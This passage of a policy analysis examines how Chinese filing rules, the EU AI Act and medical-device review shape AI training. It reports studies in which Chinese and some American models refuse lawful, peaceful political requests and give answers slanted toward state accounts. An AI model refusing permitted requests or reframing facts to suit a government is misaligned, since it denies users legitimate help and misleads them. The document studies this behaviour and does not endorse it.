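In one exchange with Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, a filter acted separately from the model. The researchers asked who leads China, and the model correctly named Xi Jinping. The service then withdrew the answer and displayed a content-security warning. Filtering this broadly could hurt a company in its filing, because the national standard limits refusals of acceptable questions. But the researchers used services accessible from abroad, which may differ from the versions that officials test.

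Filters that read the model's answer were also inconsistent. In 349 cases a service blocked the answer to a question at least once, but it blocked all five attempts in only 29 of these. That gives a developer a reason to tune the model as well. Ablove and colleagues argue that trained refusals are themselves too inconsistent to satisfy strict legal requirements alone, so companies need filters. Both arguments seem right. The assumption that a developer chooses either a filter or retuning is therefore too simple for China, where at least DeepSeek evidently uses both.

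### The gap between Chinese and foreign models

R1's behaviour could be specific to its developer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models the same 145 questions to find out whether Chinese models in general are more restricted. Four were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

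The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Pan and Xu asked each model every question once, in random order, in each of 100 separate conversations, for up to 14,500 answers per model. With Ernie Bot, they got as close to 100 conversations as they could.

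When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The foreign models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often, 8 to 22 percent of the time compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. An error like that could result from censorship or a lack of knowledge, so the refusals are stronger evidence of censorship.

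Pan and Xu then tried to rule out innocent explanations. Chinese models may learn from Chinese text in which sensitive subjects hardly appear, in which case they should be more restricted in Chinese than in English. They were, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. (Pan and Xu did not test Ernie Bot in English.)

Thirty of the 145 questions concerned harmless political topics that people in China can read about freely, which Pan and Xu confirmed by searching for them on Baidu. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with foreign models narrowed sharply. This suggests that the gap is not mainly due to Chinese models being technically weaker or made for customers with different tastes, since either should affect answers on harmless topics as well.

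The 30 questions are good evidence that the models are not generally weak or timid, but they do little to rule out censored training data as the cause. Censors removed the sensitive material, so a model trained on what was left would also struggle most with the sensitive questions. The evidence against that explanation comes mainly from the English check, and Pan and Xu accept that training data may still account for part of the gap.

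The tested version of ChatGLM, which had a low refusal rate, came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The three later Chinese models refused three to six times as often, while foreign models changed little over the same period. This is a weak before-and-after comparison because only one of the Chinese models predates the Measures, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its relative openness.

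The researchers explicitly say they have not shown that regulation caused the refusals, because their study compares different companies' models, and those companies differ in their data, staff and customers as well as in the laws they must obey.

The study also can't establish that training changed. Pan and Xu sent their questions through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program query another. A researcher who uses an API sees only the text that comes back, so an apology may have come from the model or from a filter applied before or after the model ran. Pan and Xu caution only that API answers may not match what users of consumer apps see, but the uncertainty about where a reply came from is central to the question of training.

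Refusals by a model are easily confused with blocks by a platform's filter. In a later study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted blocks by a platform's content review as refusals. Their example is an error message from Qwen about failed "data inspection", the same wording that Ablove and colleagues had treated as a sign of a filter.

### Changing only the country

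Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of a model's weights from those of filters. They addressed another weakness of earlier work by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics. Some asked for help organising other people, and others only for help expressing an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

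The country a request concerned greatly affected how the models responded. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it steered the user towards official channels. The table gives the percentage of English-language requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
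|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models, one Chinese and one American | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Changing the setting of an otherwise identical request to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. General caution cannot explain this, because a model that was only being cautious would have refused the Canadian petition too.

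Asking the Chinese models for help organising people also raised refusals by 27.1 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for opposing the government. Even when requests supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6 to 53.7 percent if the user wanted to mobilise others. For comparable activities with no political content, organising added only 8 points.

This pattern resembles what earlier researchers found on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that might prompt collective action. A developer working only from the national standard's list of risks would have little reason to make a model refuse requests for a peaceful petition supporting the government. The refusals look more like a habit carried over from policing social media, which companies were doing long before the filing existed. But the CAC's unpublished test questions could also lead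 developers to train models this way.

The models were also stricter than the social-media pattern would predict. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without trying to organise anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models only to classify such requests, the three that never declined the task labelled them non-mobilising 95 percent of the time, so they could tell the difference but refused anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may restrict too much because they don't know exactly what the regulator allows, and being too lenient has worse consequences for them than being too strict. Spillover from ordinary safety tuning and the make-up of the training data are also possible causes, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

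Two results are reasons for caution about the headline figure. When the researchers compared whole groups of models, they estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. But with four models in each group, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels "Chinese" and "American", and 17 of them produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The difference also disappeared when the researchers excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

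The country effect was also about 42 points smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese. The models gave vague or heavily qualified help in 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting these deflections as refusals increased the country effect but did not close the gap between the languages. The 62-point effect therefore applies to conversations in English, which are presumably not the ones that worry Chinese officials most. The effect of organising people was almost the same in both languages.

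### Answering in the government's terms

Refusals are only one sign of restriction, and they may be becoming less common. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can describe pictures and have published weights. Seven were Chinese, and the tests mainly used 200 politically relevant images. The researchers counted refusals as well as answers that favoured the Chinese government's account over the documented record, such as calling the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 a military parade.

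Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, so this study comes closer than the others to following one developer over time.

| Model | Released | Answers that favoured the official account (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 33.0 | 4.6 |

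The older models were more likely to decline to answer, while the newer ones were far more likely to answer in official terms. The researchers tested published weights, so a filter on Alibaba's own service probably doesn't explain the difference.

The trend has a p-value of 0.083, above the customary limit of 0.05, but this is the lowest value that a two-sided test of rank order can give with four models. (Two of the 24 possible orders are perfectly steady, one rising and one falling, and 2/24 is 0.083.) A more serious problem is that the models also grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the last has a different architecture.

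All four also came out after the 2023 Measures, so the series can't show what Alibaba did before the filing existed. It could still show Alibaba adapting to the filing. The standard limits both forbidden answers and refusals, and training a model to answer in approved terms would help it meet both limits. Alibaba's models changed in roughly this way, but customers also dislike refusals, and Alibaba may have reduced them for that reason alone.

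The exact percentages are uncertain. Yang and colleagues used an AI judge, and the three human experts who checked its work often disagreed about what counted as favouring the official account. The judge found fewer than half of the cases that at least two of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. With a second AI judge, Chinese models still favoured the official account more than foreign ones did, but the ratio was 1.6 instead of 3.2.

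This change also makes older measurement methods less reliable. In Yang and colleagues' data, a search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of refusals but under 5 percent of answers that favoured the official account. Pan and Xu identified refusals largely by such phrases, so their main measure would miss most of the political shaping in the newest Qwen models and nearly all of R1's stock statements. A developer could make its model look more open on that measure while training it to follow the official line more closely.

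### Explanations that don't involve the filing

Some of this behaviour also appears in American models, whose developers had no Chinese filing to prepare for. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced part of it to training data. In a large open collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, but up to 24 percent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

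The researchers then continued pre-training Meta's Llama 2 on such material. After only 6,400 documents, the model's Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Commercial models showed a similar tilt. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75 percent of comparisons.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the figure from the automated comparisons was 88 percent for Claude Opus and 84 percent for GPT-4o. Messing, a co-author of the study, notes that these audits date from 2023 and 2024 and that newer models reproduce state media phrases at substantially higher rates.

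Source data is a convincing explanation for a favourable tone. Yang and colleagues found that even the two foreign image models favoured the official account more often in Chinese than in English (6.4 percent against 1.6 percent). Source data explains refusals less convincingly, because models mostly acquire them in later tuning. R1's tendency to skip its reasoning and produce a set statement also looks more like the result of deliberate training examples than of biased source data.

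However, American models also refuse more requests about China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of ten commercial models, eight from American companies and two from DeepSeek. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about five places that punish political criticism, including China, and 14 percent of those about five freer ones. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that the difference is statistically significant. The refusals probably came from the models themselves, because the Board had switched off the cloud services' optional filters.

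Models varied widely around this average. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and once wrote that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five flyers about Xi, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash refused no request for a flyer or limerick about anyone. Google presumably trained both models on much the same text, so later training is a more likely cause of the difference than source data.

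The Board could not determine the cause, and warned that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* mentions one possibility, that companies are weighing legal risk. It also notes that Meta funds the Board but had no role in the research.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, setting a request in China raised refusals by 62 points among Chinese models and by 23 points among American ones. If Chinese developers would otherwise have behaved like American ones, about 39 points of the increase come from something specific to Chinese developers. This rough estimate is based on only eight models, and it doesn't separate the effect of the filing from other differences, such as the developers' data, their customers and the rest of Chinese law.

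Market caution could explain part of this. A Chinese bank or retailer does not want its chatbot to discuss Tiananmen, largely because the state punishes such talk, and a developer that wants its business will tune its model to avoid the subject. Market caution is therefore partly an indirect effect of regulation. A preference for bland products would also have shown up in the answers to Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions.

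Liability for content after launch is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The 2023 Measures prohibit content such as incitement to subversion, whether or not officials have tested the service, and the CAC can punish a company at any time. One example shows that this pressure can affect training data. Pan and Xu quote an official report that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting text from the web during the CAC's 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. That campaign targeted services already online, so a company that never had to file would have faced much the same pressure.

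The filing may add to the pressure to change how a model is trained, because the national standard grades the model's unfiltered answers. That gives a company a specific reason to change the weights even if its filter works. R1's restrictions are consistent with that incentive but don't prove that it caused them. Filters miss some answers, so a company afraid of punishment after launch might also tune its model as a backup. DeepSeek may also have wanted to maintain only one version of R1 for its own service and for download.

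### A comparison that could settle it

The best evidence would be copies of one model saved before the company began preparing its filing, on the day it applied, and on the day the CAC accepted the filing. Researchers would run each copy privately, without filters, on questions that are in neither the company's test question bank nor the CAC's tests. They would count stock statements and slanted answers as well as refusals.

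Changes made between application and acceptance would mostly be responses to the officials' tests. Changes made before the application are more relevant here because they could show a developer anticipating the review, but they could equally be ordinary improvements. To tell which, the researchers would also need a version of the same model that the company did not have to file, such as one for business customers. Both versions would share their pre-training and be subject to China's wider controls on content. If the company gave political tuning only to the version it had to file, the filing would be the likely cause, unless the business version faced lighter enforcement after launch.

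If both versions were tuned equally, the reason could be the wider censorship system, or the company could have reused the tuning it did for the filing. Dated instructions to the people who wrote the tuning examples could help show which, especially if they mentioned the CAC's questions or the standard's pass marks.

The testing would be inexpensive. With 500 questions for each version, the difference between refusal rates of 30 and 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so the test could detect it. But a single company might be unusual, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison at many companies.

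If some provincial CAC offices go much further beyond the published minimum than others, researchers could also compare how far companies in strict and lenient provinces retuned their models, since all of them face the same national law on content. The researchers would have to account for the fact that the largest developers are concentrated in a few places. They would also need help from the companies, which hold any saved copies of the models, or from the CAC, which knows what each office asked for.

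## EU conformity assessment and the example of medical AI

In China, officials can keep a public chatbot offline until its answers satisfy them. Under the EU's AI Act, most makers of high-risk systems will instead decide for themselves whether they comply, and no government body will test their systems before they go on sale. The Act's requirements for these systems don't apply yet, so there is little evidence of how they affect training. Medical AI has a longer record, because makers of trained diagnostic models have needed clearance in Europe and the United States for years.

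### Which systems the Act covers, and when

A system can count as high-risk under the Act because it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III. The European Commission's examples include scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets credit and identifying people remotely by their faces. A system can also count as high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety check under the laws in Annex I. Much medical software falls into this second group.

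In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the sensitive uses (to December 2027) and by a year for regulated products (to August 2028). The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. A maker who follows these "harmonised standards" is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A developer planning a training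 run today therefore knows the Act's general requirements for data but not the detailed tests that would satisfy them.

A maker can also escape the duties by launching early. If it has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units without a conformity assessment. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

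A company with a CV sorter ready in autumn 2027 therefore has a reason to launch it before December and then leave it unchanged. If retraining counted as a significant design change, the exemption would discourage the company from improving its model. In the short run, the expected assessment may affect launch dates more than training.

### What the Act asks of training

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires makers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They should then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate and give users the information they need.

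This order seems to favour retraining over filters, but the article covers the whole system, and a filter is arguably part of the system's design. China's national standard is much stricter on this point because it grades the model without filters.

The maker must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act has no equivalent of China's 90 percent pass mark. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions. If a model turns out less accurate than its maker hoped, the maker could retrain it, or declare a lower figure and argue that this is still appropriate.

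The European Commission's *Article 10* sets the clearest requirements for training. Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker must check the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take measures against them. It must also consider where and in what setting people will use the system.

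Suppose a company trains a CV sorter on Dutch and Polish applications and tests it on a sample that is 90 percent Dutch. The sorter judges 94 percent of the Dutch applications correctly but only 74 percent of the Polish ones. Its overall score is 92 percent, which would look fine to a buyer in Warsaw. A company that took Article 10 seriously would test the Polish applications separately and discover the problem. It could then retrain the sorter with more Polish applications, or satisfy the article without changing the model by selling it only in the Netherlands.

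A company that builds on somebody else's general-purpose model has a further difficulty, because it may never see the pre-training data. The amended Act requires it to agree in writing with its supplier on the information and technical access it needs. If another company turns a developer's finished system into a high-risk one, the developer must help that company too, unless the developer has clearly specified that the system should not be used this way. Some developers can therefore avoid the obligation by excluding such use in their terms.

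### Who does the checking

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43*, as amended in 2026.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, exams and credit | The maker |
| Biometrics, if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
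| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if a notified body is needed | A public supervisory authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

A public authority does the assessment only in the fourth row. The 2026 changes made the Commission's AI Office responsible for some other third-party assessments, mainly where one company builds both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, but the Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies.

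For most sensitive uses, the maker carries out the assessment itself. As Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out, the maker verifies its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements and checks its design process. A maker cannot fail this review in the way a company can fail to satisfy the CAC, but it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover if the authorities later find that it broke the rules. The pressure to change training comes from that later enforcement, and it will be weak if companies think the authorities are unlikely to check.

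A notified body has far more power to affect training. Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, it examines the maker's quality management and technical documentation. It can get access to the training data, and it must run its own tests if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. If it still cannot determine whether the system complies after trying all other reasonable means, it can ask for access to the trained model, including the weights.

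Under Annex VII, if the training data fall short of the requirements, the maker must retrain the system before applying again. Article 43 extends that rule to AI in regulated products. This unusually direct link between an assessment and training gives makers good reason to get the data right beforehand, because retraining after a refusal would mean paying for both the training and the assessment twice.

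It is hard to predict how strict notified bodies will be. Makers can generally choose which body to use and pay it for the work, which gives the body some reason to be accommodating. Bodies that already assess other regulated products can also assess AI in those products for now, if authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

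The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other sensitive uses. It would have to consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Looking for early preparation

If companies change how they train models because of these duties before December 2027, they must be acting in anticipation, since no assessor can yet have sent a system back. That makes this period a good time to study anticipation. The best evidence would be dated records showing that, because of Article 10, a company bought extra data, tested a model separately on different groups of people or retrained it. A European version trained differently from the one sold elsewhere would also be useful evidence.

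Lawmakers evidently expected companies to do some early work on data. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need sensitive personal data that privacy law normally stops it from using. The 2026 amendments allow such use under strict safeguards, and the European Union brought the permission forward so that makers could detect and correct bias to prepare for the later duties. This removes an obstacle to changes earlier in development, but it isn't evidence of how many companies have made them.

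The available surveys suggest that many companies are still working out what the law requires of them. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues interviewed ten experts, mostly in Germany, and received 15 responses to an online survey of people who develop AI or handle compliance (*From Obligation to Specification*, 2026). They found that organisations often lacked a structured way to record their obligations, pass changes in the law on to projects and keep evidence that they had complied. Of the survey respondents, 47 percent spent less than ten hours a month on mapping and checking obligations.

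The 47 percent is seven of 15 respondents, some of whom the researchers recruited through their own contacts. People who answer a half-hour survey about the AI Act are probably more interested in it than their colleagues elsewhere. If even they are at an early stage, widespread retraining for the Act seems unlikely. But a company could have improved its training data without yet having a good system for tracking legal duties.

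*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) covered a much larger population, the public pages of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, up to September 2026. Among about 4.2 million description pages, more than a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes, just over 1,500 mentioned the Act. Most statements about compliance concerned who was responsible for it, and few explained how anyone had achieved it.

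These results are weak evidence about training because Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read only the titles and messages attached to changes, and a developer can rebalance a dataset without mentioning the law there. Most models on the platform are also not high-risk systems, and companies that make hiring or credit software often keep their models private.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite a study by Kapitsaki that compared 11,682 popular dataset descriptions with Article 10's themes. Only 3.47 percent described where the data came from, and 6.81 percent had a section on bias and limitations. A maker that wants to use a poorly documented dataset in a high-risk system would have to find much of the missing information itself or choose other data. Growing demand for well-documented datasets as the deadline approaches would suggest that the Act is affecting training.

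### Why medical models stop learning

Medical AI shows what happens when an outside reviewer examines trained models before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them in the United States, and notified bodies assess them in the EU under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021.

The review's most visible effect on these models is that makers freeze them. A model could, in principle, keep learning from every new patient, but test results describe only the version tested, so the regulator has no evidence about later versions. In the United States, a maker must also apply again for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the models it had authorised by then were typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same result and use did not change the model.

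The rules affect a model's weights by giving companies an obvious reason to freeze them. Some companies would freeze their models anyway, because hospitals want predictable software and a model that keeps learning can get worse. But the review makes it much harder for companies to let their models keep learning.

Freezing can also keep a worse model in use. Suppose a program detects 90 percent of cases of a disease, and retraining on new data would raise this to 92 percent. If doctors use it on 10,000 patients with the disease each year, the better version would find 200 more cases. During a six-month review, the old version would miss about 100 cases that the new one would have found. The maker may also decide that such a small gain isn't worth another application.

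American law now lets makers reduce this problem with a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI in December 2024. In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. The second part covers how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model and deliver the update, and which tests the new version must pass.

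For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it each year with scans from new machines. The plan could require every new version to detect at least 90 percent of strokes and clear at least 88 percent of healthy patients. If the retrained model scored 92 and 89 percent, the maker could release it without another application. If it scored 94 and 85 percent, the maker would have to keep the old version, even though the old version detected fewer strokes. The plan could not cover adding a different disease, because changes must keep the device within its intended use.

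With such a plan, a regulator reviews training before it happens, and the company agrees which data it will add and what it will accept as an improvement. This is the clearest example so far of a pre-release assessment affecting later training, although a company could just write down what it already intended to do.

The AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when a system that has already passed one is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Makers of other high-risk systems could therefore face the same choice between freezing a model and planning its retraining in detail.

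### Narrower uses and the choice of patients

A maker can also limit the review by claiming a narrower use for its product. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The authorisation covered adults aged 22 and over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and specified one camera, the Topcon NW400.

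The authorisation was based on a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program detected 87.2 percent of the patients whose disease was more than mild, against a target of 85 percent they had set beforehand.

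Limiting a program to one camera protects patients, because a model may perform poorly on images unlike those it was trained on, but the limit doesn't change the model's weights. A maker that wanted to cover more cameras might have to collect new images and retrain the model, so claiming a narrower use can substitute for changing how the model is trained.

Reviewers could also push companies to train on a wider range of patients by requiring good results at several hospitals. Public records suggest that the FDA often did not require this. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. Ninety-three summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 reported how well the device worked for different demographic groups. For 126 of the devices, the only studies were retrospective, which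 means they used existing data.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from one American hospital system. The models did substantially worse on X-rays from two other systems. A company could therefore pass a test at a single site with a model trained on too narrow a population.

Later reviews covered many more devices and still found large gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for 505. Of these, about 8 percent had a prospective study, which follows patients from the start, and 29 percent had results broken down by sex. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that the summaries for only 3.6 percent of 692 devices reported the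 race or ethnicity of study participants.

Public summaries can leave out evidence that companies gave the FDA confidentially, so these figures probably understate how much testing companies did. The figures also mostly concern test data. None of the three reviews compared a company's training data with what it would have used if it had not expected FDA review, so it is unknown how clearance affects which patients' data companies train on. Companies would have had a stronger reason to broaden their data, though, if the FDA had routinely required results from several sites.

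The evidence of an effect on paperwork is better. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices for how fully they described the model, its data and its performance. The average was 3.3 out of 17. Scores rose by 0.88 points after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. The increase is small, other trends may have contributed, and a developer can describe a model more fully without improving it.

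### Delay and departure

Regulation has affected when and where companies sell medical devices much more visibly than how they design them. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern studied high-risk devices that needed full FDA approval. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than the ones that followed. She estimated that such a delay would add at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

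Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell markedly once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Uncertainty about what the regulator wanted, rather than the difficulty of understanding new technology, seems to have caused much of the delay. Small companies were also less likely to be first in a new market, which fits the idea that they found the extra cost harder to bear.

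Stern studied devices in general, and she measured time in review, not changes in design. Her results are still relevant to the AI Act because the standards are late, which puts the first makers of high-risk AI in much the same position as the pioneers in her study. Such a company may prefer to let a competitor go first, however good it thinks its own training data is.

A more recent example is the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires more clinical evidence than the older rules and moved much diagnostic software into classes that need a notified body. Existing devices also needed new certificates, and there were too few notified bodies to issue them all in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, because it feared device shortages.

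In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, an industry association, about half of the responding companies said they were giving, or would give, the EU lower priority as the first place to seek approval for new devices. The association was campaigning for lighter rules, and companies that struggle with a law are more likely to answer a survey about it. A company's stated plans are also weaker evidence than its later actions.

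According to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*, the European Commission's own evaluation also indicated that the rules were causing high and often disproportionate compliance costs and delays, although they were making devices safer and more effective and increasing transparency.

A company that withdraws a device from the EU or launches it in the United States first has not changed how it trained the model. Withdrawals can still change the average quality of the models that European doctors use, even if no model is retrained. The average rises if the weakest products leave, and it may fall if small companies with good products leave. To measure the effect on training, researchers would have to follow individual products over time, including those whose makers left the market.

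Europe may also soon change the rules for medical AI again. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed simplifying the device rules and moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where most of the Act does not apply directly. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery but not medical devices, so Article 10's requirements for training data are still due to apply to medical AI from August 2028.

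## EU duties on general-purpose models

A company that builds a CV sorter on someone else's general-purpose model will have to put the sorter through a conformity assessment, but the model's developer will not have to put the model through one. The assessment checks a system against the requirements for its intended purpose, and a model that can both debug code and translate contracts has no single purpose. EU lawmakers instead gave developers of these models separate duties, under which they document their own work, manage their own risks and can launch without anyone's approval.

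Some of the EU's duties on general-purpose models apply while the developer is still collecting data or running pre-training, so they could affect training more directly than a check on the finished model.

### What the Act requires, and when

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document how they trained and tested it, and give information to companies that build on it. They must also publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy that respects publishers who have reserved their rights, for example through a machine-readable notice refusing data mining. Most open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties but still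 need the copyright policy and the summary.

A second set of duties covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons among these risks.

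In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life and expects the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on. Because developers reserve their chips in advance, they should estimate the total compute before the run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they should notify the Commission within two weeks, even if the run has not begun.

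| Duty | Who has it | When it first matters |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | All developers | While collecting data |
| Notification | Developers expecting to pass 10^25 operations | Before pre-training, if the estimate is high enough |
| Risk assessment, mitigation and cybersecurity | Developers of systemic-risk models | From the start of pre-training |
| Technical documentation | All, except most open-source developers | At release, though the developer needs records from training |
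| Public summary of training content | All developers | At release |
| Model report under the Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | At release |

The developer has to provide very little information when it notifies the Commission, mainly the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method of estimating it. The developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class because it is less capable than the most advanced models. But the Commission will not accept the argument that existing or planned safeguards remove the risk. A developer therefore can't avoid its Article 55 duties through safety tuning, though it can use safety tuning to meet them.

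The public summary might affect training even though it comes out at release. The Commission's template asks developers to list the most heavily scraped websites, which could discourage a developer from using a pirate library. But a developer could also publish an embarrassing list without changing how it trains its models.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's guidelines do not require developers to retrain these models if they cannot redo the original data collection. The duties could affect successor models, but they give developers little reason to change the weights of a model already on sale.

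### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which developers can use to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter sets out what the Commission calls "state-of-the-art practices" for the most advanced models.

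Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that defines how much risk it will accept. It also runs lighter evaluations at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. By release, it must normally give the Commission's AI Office a model report. The report describes the model, the evaluation results and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch.

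The Code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and tuning the model to refuse, as well as filtering inputs and outputs and giving access in stages. The developer chooses which to use. China's standard grades a model's unfiltered answers, whereas a signatory of the Code can argue that a good filter makes a risky model acceptable. That argument fails for a developer that publishes the weights, since users can run the model without the filter. The Code should therefore affect training most for advanced open-weight models.

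According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic also signed. No large Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

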